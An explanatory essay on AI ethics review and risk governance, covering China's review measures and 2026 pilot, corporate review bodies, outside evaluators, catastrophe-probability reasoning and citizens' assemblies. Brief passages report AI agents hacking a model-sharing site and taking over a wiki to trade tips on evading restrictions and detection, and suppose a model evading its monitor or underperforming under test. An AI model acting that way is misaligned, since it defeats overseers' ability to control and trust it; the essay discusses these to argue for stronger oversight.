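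After a project is approved, its leader must report any change in the risks. The committee reviews each approved project, generally at least once every 12 months, and can suspend or end it. Two members can handle a routine follow-up, a small change to the plan, or a project whose risks are no greater than those of everyday life. If they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse approval, the case goes to the full committee.

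### The second review

Three kinds of AI development also need a review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

The 2023 rules already listed all three, along with four kinds of biological and medical research. The grid agent would fall into the third group. A chatbot that millions of people ask about politics might well fall into the second. It is less clear whether the list covers a powerful general-purpose model that a company uses only to speed up its own AI research, although this is one of the uses that people concerned about frontier AI worry about most.

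Once a listed project has passed its first review, the organisation applies for the second. Companies and institutions under the central government apply to the relevant ministry, and all others apply to a provincial department. The ministry or department sets up a panel with at least five respected specialists in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody from the committee that did the first review can take part. The panel examines whether that committee followed the rules and whether its judgement was reasonable. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of all the panel's members.

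The panel sends back its opinion within 30 days, and the organisation's own committee bases its final decision on that opinion. A negative opinion should be enough to stop a listed project, even if the committee disagrees, because the 2023 rules make it a violation to carry out one that has not passed both reviews.

The measures set no deadline for the whole process or for three of its steps. In the example timeline below, a provincial power company applies on 1 March to develop the grid agent, both sets of reviewers take their full 30 days, and everyone else is fairly quick.

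| Step | Legal limit | Time taken | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's project leader applies | None | | 1 March |
| The committee accepts the file | None | 5 days | 6 March |
| The committee approves the project provisionally | 30 days, can be extended | 30 days | 5 April |
| The company requests the expert review | None | 7 days | 12 April |
| The panel gives its opinion | 30 days | 30 days | 12 May |
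| The committee makes its final decision | None | 5 days | 17 May |

This takes 77 days, and the legal limits account for 60 of them. The final decision comes on 7 July if the committee first sends the plan back, the team needs three weeks to revise it, and the committee takes another 30 days. After approval, the company has 30 days to register the project on a national platform, and follow-up reviews take place at least every six months instead of every twelve.

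Eleven weeks seems short for reviewing a system that two million people will depend on. In that time the committee could read the file and question the engineers, but it could not observe the agent through a winter. The measures do not require the committee to test the system itself, so it may have to rely on the developer's results. The six-monthly follow-ups are therefore important, because reviewers can then ask what the agent has done in use.

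In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish within 72 hours. For a listed project, the AI measures allow 36 hours for the first review. The 2023 rules count the expert review as part of the 72 hours, so the expert panel would have the remaining 36. During an epidemic, a hospital could get a decision in three days on an AI system that helps choose which patients receive a ventilator. The 2023 rules forbid using an emergency as an excuse for lower standards, but a panel with 36 hours will probably miss things it would have noticed in a month.

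An exemption in the measures could also remove many projects from the second review. A system may not need the expert review if it already requires registration, filing or official approval under other rules that include ethical requirements, such as those on generative AI services or recommendation algorithms. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the aim as less paperwork and more efficient regulation. The exemption is sensible if the other procedure examines the same risks with equal care. But many systems that can influence public opinion are recommendation algorithms or chatbots, so the exemption may apply most often to the second group on the list. The first review is still compulsory for these systems, so the developer's own committee may be the only body that specifically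 reviews the ethics of the project.

### Reviewers, publicity and the public

Most of the reviewing in this scheme takes place inside the organisation that wants to do the research. It sets up the committee and must provide its staff, offices and money. It must also take "effective measures" to keep the committee independent, but members it employs still depend on it for salary and promotion. Members from other organisations help, but the rules set no minimum share for them, and one outsider on a committee of seven would be a much weaker check than five.

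The service centres could have a similar problem. Local authorities or ministries establish and supervise them, but organisations commission reviews from them. If a company can choose between several centres, it has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The measures at least forbid a centre from conducting both the first and second reviews of the same project.

The expert panels are more independent of the developer, since a public authority appoints them. They are not independent of the government, whose interests may differ from the public's. "Public order" is one of the ethical risks that reviewers must consider, and the second listed group covers any system that can mobilise people. In its summary of an earlier draft, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes one purpose of the reviews as confirming that AI does not undermine the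 social order led by the Communist Party. A panel could cite the same line of the list to stop an app that floods users with false rumours and one that helps tenants organise against a well-connected landlord.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell which of these had happened. Under the 2023 rules, committees are to publish their procedures, and organisations must register their committees and listed projects on the national platform and report on them every year. Government departments share this information, but neither set of rules requires anyone to publish an application, a decision or the reasons for it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the files contain trade secrets and perhaps instructions for misuse. But a short public summary of each listed project, with the conditions the panel imposed, would reveal very little of either.

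The public has had a small part in the scheme. The ministry put the draft out for comment in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The final version's list of principles adds privacy and no longer names intellectual property, though it is unclear whether the comments influenced these changes. The measures encourage "public participation", but in an article about publicity and education. Anyone can report a violation. The measures do not require committees or panels to include lay members, and do not require anyone to consult the people a system would affect.

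The penalties are hard to assess. The AI measures create no new ones and refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific research. The 2023 rules list violations, including forging an approval, starting without one and going beyond its scope, and mention civil and criminal liability. They also make the organisation mainly responsible for investigating its own staff, which may work when a researcher was careless but is a poor arrangement when management wanted the rules bypassed.

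### The 2026 pilot

On 9 May 2026 China's industry ministry announced a pilot program for AI ethics review in the provinces that already host national zones for trying out AI. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. The pilot ran for six months from 1 June, and MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) says it required companies and research institutions to carry out reviews.

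According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each province was to nominate one or two cities. The cities would help set up committees and service centres and carry out reviews, while provincial authorities would hold at least three expert reviews. MIIT, China's industry ministry, also wanted more than five technical standards and a database of cases. It planned to check progress every month and to evaluate a summary report from each city at the end of the pilot. Regions that did well could expect public recognition and preferential funding.

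So far the pilot has shown little more than that the ministry can get reviews under way. *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (姜, 2026) reports that in late August the ministry said it was organising ethics reviews and related services in several cities. The six-month pilot ended only on 30 November, so it is too early to expect a full evaluation. When the summaries arrive, the number of completed reviews will be the least useful figure, because cities were competing for money and had a strong incentive to complete many. A province might also have met the minimum of three expert reviews without seeing a hard case. It would be more useful to know how often a committee sent a plan back, what the developer changed, and whether any expert panel disagreed with a committee's earlier decision.

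### Google's council and Microsoft's reviewers

Where the law does not require an ethics review, a company can design its own. The company decides who can stop a project, who sees the findings and who pays the reviewers, and it can change any of these decisions later.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight members from universities, business and public life. The council would advise Google on difficult questions such as facial recognition, but could not stop a project. It was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April,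 nine days after announcing it.

People still disagree about whether the employees were right. Some thought a council on technologies used by everyone should include conservatives, while others thought someone hostile to a vulnerable group should not judge what is fair to it. Google had picked the members itself, so it had no neutral procedure to cite when staff challenged one of them. Choosing members by lottery or through an outside body would not have prevented the argument, but would have made it harder for Google to end it by abolishing the council. The employees had no formal role in the review, yet they had more effect on Google in those nine days than the council did.

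Microsoft's review of "sensitive uses" has lasted much longer, perhaps because it is part of the company's ordinary management. Employees must report a project if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A team in the Office of Responsible AI then examines the case and may ask for changes or restrictions. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 900 cases since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. It has also said the process led it to turn down some projects.

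These reviewers see projects early and know the technology, so they can ask for design changes while these are still easy to make. But Microsoft employs them, its executives can overrule them, and it chooses which findings to publish. The figure of 900 shows that staff use the procedure, but an outsider also needs to know how many of those projects changed or stopped. A Chinese company's committee has many of the same weaknesses, but the company breaks the rules if it goes ahead with a project the committee has refused.

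### Outside evaluators with employee access

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. The commitment took effect immediately and is part of a wider call by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. OpenAI made a similar pledge the same month.

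An evaluator with the same access as an employee could read the internal test results, check what the model is allowed to do and ask the engineers why they switched off a safeguard. With this access, outsiders could review a model before the company uses it internally.

The right to publish also matters, because companies do not always report their own failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nolan reports that researchers later discovered an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to exchange tips on avoiding restrictions and detection. An evaluator inside the company might have heard about this from a colleague and, with the right to publish, could have told the public.

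But Anthropic's promise, as Nolan describes it, covers access and publication and mentions no power to stop a project. Publication can put pressure on a company if customers, employees or governments respond, but it works poorly against a danger that arrives quickly. Suppose an evaluator finds on a Monday that a new model can get around the software that monitors it, and the company plans to give the model to all its engineers on Wednesday. A careful report might take three weeks. A right to delay internal use for, say, 14 days would be more useful, and it would do the company little harm if the evaluator turned out to be wrong. Evaluators might abuse this right or be too cautious, so the company would need a way to appeal, preferably to a body that neither side had chosen.

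How to pay evaluators also seems to be an open question. If Anthropic pays them directly, they will know that a harsh report could lose them the next contract, even if nobody at the company threatens them. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades, since the companies they audit pay them. A government could instead charge every frontier developer a fee and let a public body hire the evaluators. Without a government scheme, a company could pay several years in advance into a fund that it does not control. Neither method removes every conflict of interest, because the evaluators may also hope for a job at the company or come to like the people they work with.

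For now, the company can withdraw the promise it made in an essay. Outsiders can judge whether the company is keeping it by looking for the evaluators' names, the terms of their contracts and, above all, published findings that embarrass the company. A legislature could make the same arrangement a legal duty, with penalties for refusing access and protection for evaluators who publish. It could also require the project to wait for the reviewers' approval, as the Chinese rules do and the pledge apparently does not. Besides reporting a danger, the evaluators would then have to decide how much of it was acceptable, often without a good estimate of how likely it was.

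## Judging severe harms whose probability is unknown

A reviewer of a new kind of AI system usually has no accident record. With a good record, the standard method is to calculate the expected harm by multiplying a harm's probability by its severity. In an example from Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a one-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths. A reviewer can then weigh those 100 deaths against the project's benefits.

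Expected harm stops being a useful guide when experts dispute the probability. Suppose the AI agent that runs a region's electricity grid could cause a month-long blackout and kill 5,000 people. One engineer puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, so the expected toll is either 50 deaths or 0.005. Averaging the probabilities doesn't help much, because the ordinary average gives an expected toll of 25 deaths, while the geometric average, which treats every factor of ten equally, gives 0.5.

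*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that reviewers have to work with rough probability estimates, because the probabilities in risk management are often contested and doing nothing is also a choice. Reviewers can still ask how an estimate might be wrong, and for very small probabilities the answer often matters more than the estimate itself.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Experts make mistakes, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account. If a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. The full probability has to include the possibility that it isn't:

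P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it contains a serious flaw.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument in the one-in-a-billion report is flawed. If it is flawed, the reviewer would put the risk of catastrophe at one in ten thousand. The first term of the formula is 0.999 times one in a billion, or about one in a billion. The second is one in a thousand times one in ten thousand, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report.

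The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Total probability, rounded |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 10 million |
| The report's figure falls to 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 million |
| The report's figure rises to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The chance of a flaw rises to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| The chance of a flaw falls to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| The risk if flawed rises to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
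| The risk if flawed falls to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

Making the report's own figure a thousand times smaller would lower the total estimated risk by only about 1%, because the possibility of a flaw in the report accounts for the other 99%. But for an ordinary risk of 1 in 1,000, allowing for a possible flaw makes almost no difference to the estimate.

A second safety argument helps much more. If it is independent of the first and equally reliable, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls back to about one in a billion. But two arguments by the same team, using the same theory, are not independent. If the second has a one in ten chance of being flawed when the first is, the total risk is about one in 90 million.

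There is some evidence on how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, despite strong reasons to be careful. In 1954 the physicists who designed an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

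The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it. A critic can pick a value large enough to make almost any project look reckless, while a developer can pick a tiny one. A project may also be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The formula therefore rarely settles a case, but it gives reviewers a reason to ask the developer who has checked the argument and what would happen if it were wrong.

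Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. That reply is convincing for pencils, but it doesn't settle cases where scientists have described a way the catastrophe could happen, however unlikely.

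### The RHIC and LHC reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started, newspapers reported that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself and might eventually consume the Earth.

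The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review this and two other disaster scenarios. He had already told the public on 19 July that there was no chance of a disaster. On 12 August, while the panel was still working, Martha Krebs of the US Department of Energy formally approved the start of operations, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999). The panel finished in late September and found no reason for delay. The machine had not yet reached the energies in question, so a different finding could still have stopped it. But Johnson cites the judge Richard Posner's complaint that every panel member either planned to take part in the RHIC programme or wanted its results for their own work.

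In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable and negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make one. They thought each of these unlikely. They also noted that iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, and the Moon has survived. The comparison is imperfect because RHIC collides gold, which is much heavier than iron and much rarer in cosmic rays.

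Under one set of cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk was no higher than about 1 in 10,000. The first version of the report mistakenly called this "a comfortable margin of error". After criticism from the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, the panel recalculated the limit as 1 in 100,000, dropped the word "comfortable" and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) calculated that even the new limit allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. The true risk could be zero, but Johnson notes that US regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

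RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues rightly count this as a flaw in an important safety argument, although the argument's conclusion still held after the correction.

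CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had more layers of review for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). A panel found no danger in 2003, and CERN's management later commissioned an update from five physicists, four of them CERN staff. In their update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes would.

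One weakness of this comparison is that cosmic rays produce fast-moving particles, which might fly straight through the Earth, while a collider could produce slow ones that stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore made three arguments about microscopic black holes. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without visible harm. If they were both stable and neutral, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

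Ord and colleagues praised this design because each argument guards against a possible failure of the one before, but they did not think it was enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had given a reason to believe that it was. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five physicists, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but anyone who doubts the argument behind that figure has no reason to be reassured by it.

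Five members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then examined the work and endorsed it completely in the *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. The full committee, which CERN describes as 20 independent external scientists, agreed unanimously. On 19 June 2008 the CERN Council, the laboratory's governing body of member-state delegates, "took note" of this conclusion, according to the minutes of the *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008). The minutes record no vote on how much risk would be acceptable.

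The colliders were almost certainly safe, and the physicists had good reasons for thinking so, but the institutions' decision-making was much weaker. At both laboratories, management chose who wrote the safety report, and no one outside physics had a formal say in what risk the rest of the world should bear. Lawsuits to stop RHIC failed. Brookhaven later increased the collision rate and started using copper and uranium nuclei, and Johnson found that it had made no new safety assessment. Kent advised agreeing on an acceptable risk limit well before any experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it. That would be useful for AI too, although by Dahl's argument experts alone should not set the limit.

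### How far experts disagree about AI

Physicists gave such tiny probabilities for a collider disaster that most of the risk came from the chance that their arguments were flawed. Correcting for flawed arguments makes little difference to the large probabilities many AI experts give for an AI disaster, but these experts disagree widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20%, by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the estimate of another leading researcher, Yann LeCun, as below 0.01%. Some of these people are estimating the chance of human extinction and others the chance of a permanent loss of human control, and many give no date.

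In a survey, at least everyone answers the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a large 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer results from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also includes "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

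| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Nearly the same question | Median about 50% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | AI's share of the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3 percentage points of a mean of 5% |
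| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | An AI incident kills 50 or more people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | Median 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters, May–June 2026 | The same incident | Median 70% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so its answers are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. The 2023 survey is better evidence, though Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises it for framing the question around extinction. Its organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about such outcomes in four ways and got medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. These similar results address the concern about exact wording, but researchers may still have no good basis for any of these numbers.

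Experts in a University of Queensland study (2026) were even more concerned about the near future. They thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce the risks. With realistic safeguards, the number fell to five. But "catastrophe" included more than $100 billion in financial losses as well as more than a million deaths, so a wave of fraud could qualify without killing nearly that many people. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their estimates after reading one another's reasoning. It adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks.

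Forecasts would remain uncertain even if decision-makers knew which expert to trust. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. This may help explain the disagreement, since these experts might worry more if they knew more. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety, and the survey can't easily separate the two explanations.

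A reviewer can sometimes avoid choosing between conflicting risk estimates by working out how high the risk must be to justify a precaution. Suppose two more months of testing would cost a company $200 million and remove a tenth of the risk of an accident that kills a million people. If society is willing to spend $10 million to save a life, the testing is worthwhile if it saves at least 20 lives in expectation, which requires an accident risk of at least 1 in 5,000. Two experts who put the risk at 1% and 40% can then agree on the testing without resolving their disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a similar approach on a larger scale to find how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

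### Safety cases

Most of these forecasts concern AI as a whole, but a reviewer usually has to judge one system. To inform that judgment, a developer can write a safety case, which industries such as nuclear power have used for decades. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim about a system's safety. The simplest kind for AI is an "inability" argument, in which the developer argues that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm.

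Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can control laboratory robots, and claims that it cannot guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. That claim depends on at least four others:

1. The tests covered every step at which a novice would need help.
2. The testers gave the model good instructions and tools.
3. The model's test results reflected its full ability.
4. Nobody can cheaply add the missing ability after release.

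Engineers call a specific doubt about such a claim a "defeater". The second claim is in doubt if an outside team gets the model to complete a step that the developer's testers thought it couldn't. The third fails if the model scores worse when it can tell that it is being tested. The fourth fails if a student restores the missing ability with a few hundred dollars of extra training. Even if no one finds a defeater, a reviewer who is 95% confident of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only 81% confident that all four are true. The chance of a flaw in the formula by Ord and colleagues is then 19%, so one in a thousand looks very optimistic.

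Ordinary mistakes can also undermine a safety case. A safety case for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would presumably have included the claim that the models had no internet access, which turned out to be false.

The developer usually writes the safety case, and has the same reason as Brookhaven's director to want a particular answer. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk objectively and another argue that the danger is real, with several rounds of mutual criticism. It would also help if reviewers wrote down, before giving approval, which findings would lead them to withdraw it. Neither measure does much about harms that nobody on either team has thought of.

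### Rules that need no agreed probability

If the safety case is weak and the experts still disagree, a reviewer can use rules that do not require a probability. The best known is precaution, which means acting against a plausible threat before it is fully proved. One strict version, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's objection that every option may carry some risk of disaster applies here too. Another problem is what philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". If a large enough catastrophe justifies action at any probability, anyone can stop a project by inventing a bigger catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. A reviewer could also require critics to describe a plausible way for the disaster to happen, but this rule would ignore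 dangers that nobody can yet describe.

Another rule is to prefer decisions that people can reverse. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of release differently, even if no one can estimate the probability of harm. However, a decision that is reversible in principle may not be in practice, as with the grid agent once the engineers who could replace it have retired. Refusing a technology can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a patient dies before a treatment becomes available.

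Developers can also introduce a technology in small steps and watch what happens. This works well when failures are frequent, visible and limited, because people can learn from the early ones. It gives much less assurance about rare disasters than it seems to. If the grid agent runs one district for 1,000 days without a fatal blackout, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000 days. To rule out a rate above one in a million days with the same confidence, the region would need about three million days, or 8,200 years, without a fatal blackout. Small steps also fail when harm appears late or only on a large scale, and by then it may be impossible to undo. The legal scholars Clayton Gillette and James Krier, whom Johnson quotes, make the same point about delayed and irreversible harm in general.

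The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel combines several of these ideas. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, regards the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, and asks when such an experiment is acceptable. He began with the ethics of medical research, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted its principles into 16 conditions:

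| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way of learning about the risks and benefits remains. Someone monitors the risks and protects privacy. Those in charge are able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable, expand deliberately, stay flexible enough to avoid dependence on the technology, and do not weaken society's resilience. |
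| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Everyone's responsibilities are clear. |
| Respecting autonomy | The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit. The hazards and benefits are fairly distributed. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation. |

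Reviewers can apply these conditions without knowing the probability of harm. Van de Poel asks only whether benefits are reasonable to expect, because weighing them against risks would require knowledge that nobody has yet. He replaces individual consent with approval by a democratic body. He also gives the experiment's subjects the right to influence it and to withdraw from it, so that a majority cannot simply sacrifice a minority.

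The framework would support a trial of the grid agent in one district, with a staffed control room and compensation for anyone it harms. It would be less useful for a technology that could cause a worldwide catastrophe, because nobody can withdraw from that risk and there may be no one left to compensate. Van de Poel insists that the list of conditions is not a checklist and allows stronger moral reasons to override any of them. A developer could therefore accept that a project fails three conditions and still argue that its benefits are more important, while an opponent could use the same failures as grounds for refusal. The framework has no weights for deciding between them. Van de Poel expects ethical and public debate to settle such disputes, but leaves how to organise that debate for another article.

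## Running a public deliberation on an AI question

Organisers of citizens' assemblies have a fairly standard way of holding the kind of public debate van de Poel has in mind. They choose a question, recruit members by lottery and brief them, have them question experts, discuss the question in small groups and vote, and then publish a report. In 2026, Snohomish County, an area of about 870,000 people north of Seattle, followed these steps to get advice on its use of AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the county was the first place in the United States to use an assembly for AI policy.

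### Choosing a question that citizens can answer

An organiser could give an assembly at least four tasks in AI governance: stating values, diagnosing incidents, choosing emergency responses and reviewing conduct afterwards. Stating values and reviewing conduct suit citizens much better than the other two.

Stating values means saying what an AI system should be for and how much risk its benefits are worth. If Dahl is right, experts have no special authority here, and an assembly's slowness does no harm. For the grid agent, residents could say whether homes or factories should lose power first, or how much cheaper electricity would have to be to justify a small risk of a long blackout. The main danger is vagueness. An engineer can't design a system from a request for "safe and fair AI", so a good question makes members choose between two things they want.

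A citizens' assembly is badly placed to diagnose an incident. When one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, someone with technical skill had to read the logs and work out why. Recruiting an assembly also takes months, and showing a hundred strangers exactly how a safeguard failed could help others repeat the failure.

An emergency leaves even less time, but an assembly can decide beforehand what officials may do. It might allow them to disconnect the grid agent without asking anyone, forbid them from cutting power to hospitals, and require them to return to the normal rules within a week.

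Once investigators have established what happened, a panel of citizens can judge whether the people in charge acted acceptably, for example whether two months was too long for a company to overlook a false police tip. Panel members know the outcome, which may make them too harsh about decisions that were reasonable at the time. Organisers can reduce this bias by first showing them only what the staff knew then.

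The wording of the question also affects whether members can refuse the technology. "How should the region introduce the grid agent?" takes its introduction for granted, so a better question would be "Should the region use the grid agent, and if so on what conditions?" Naming the alternatives, such as paying more to recruit engineers, would be better still.

A question can also be too broad. Over three months, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries developed 23 recommendations on "democratic resilience" for the European Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* lists AI among their topics, along with social media, media literacy, inequality, crisis preparedness and several others. The panel had three sessions to cover all these topics, so it could not have gone far into any one.

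### How many people, and which ones

Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the Snohomish assembly, mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative group of 40 from the people who replied. It also hand-delivered about 250 invitations to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 of the 40 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. The "40 residents" in New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* are therefore the people selected.

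Statistics can show how much a group of this size reveals about everyone else. If n people are a simple random sample and a share p of them votes yes, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A simple lottery can also miss a small minority altogether. If the minority makes up 5% of the population, the chance that none of the n people selected belongs to it is 0.95ⁿ.

| Members | Margin of error on an even split | Chance of nobody from a 5% minority |
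|---|---|---|
| 29 | 18 points | 23% |
| 40 | 15 points | 13% |
| 100 | 10 points | 0.6% |
| 471 | 4.5 points | Practically zero |

The last row is the size of a panel that South Korea convened on nuclear reactors in 2017. With 40 members, an even split is consistent with 35% to 65% support in the population, so a narrow vote in a small assembly is almost useless as a measure of public opinion. A lopsided vote is more informative. If 24 of 29 members agree, a standard method for small samples puts support in the population between 65% and 92%. Small assemblies therefore have good reason to require large majorities.

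These ranges describe what the whole population would think if everyone had gone through the same process, which nobody can check. Assemblies are also useful for more than estimating opinion, because forty people can hear one another's reasons and draft proposals together, which is much harder for several hundred.

Most organisers use stratified selection instead of a simple lottery, drawing a set number of volunteers from each demographic group. If a minority makes up 5% of the county, two of the 40 places go to its members, which removes the 13% chance that a simple lottery would leave it out. Two people still have little say, though, and the minority loses half its seats if one of them doesn't attend. Stratification also works only for traits whose share of the population is known, usually from a census.

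Selecting volunteers to match the county's demographics does not solve the problem of refusals. Most people ignore the invitation letters, and those who accept may differ from their neighbours in ways that no census records. Suppose an organiser sends 15,000 letters and 20% of the recipients are very worried about AI. If 6% of the worried recipients accept, compared with 2% of everyone else, 180 of the 420 volunteers, or 43%, will be very worried. The organiser could then match the county perfectly on age, gender, ethnicity and postcode and still select about twice as many worried people as there should be.

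Organisers can ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and stratify by the answers to match a good opinion survey. Some people refuse surveys too, but answering ten questions takes far less commitment than giving up three weekends. Money and childcare also help people who would like to come but can't afford to, though they are unlikely to attract someone who distrusts the government or finds the subject dull. Civic Genius provided childcare and paid each member $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is less than Washington's minimum wage.

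### GM Nation? and the people who turn up

Refusals distort a recruited group, but self-selection usually distorts open meetings more. In 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and more than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

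To find out whether these views were typical, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. Split into ten small groups, these people met twice, with a fortnight in between to read and think. They started out less certain. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks, but also more willing to accept that GM crops might have some benefits, for example in medicine or for poorer countries. In a separate survey of about 1,400 people that summer, a little over a third opposed GM food, roughly one in eight supported it, and many of the rest had no firm view.

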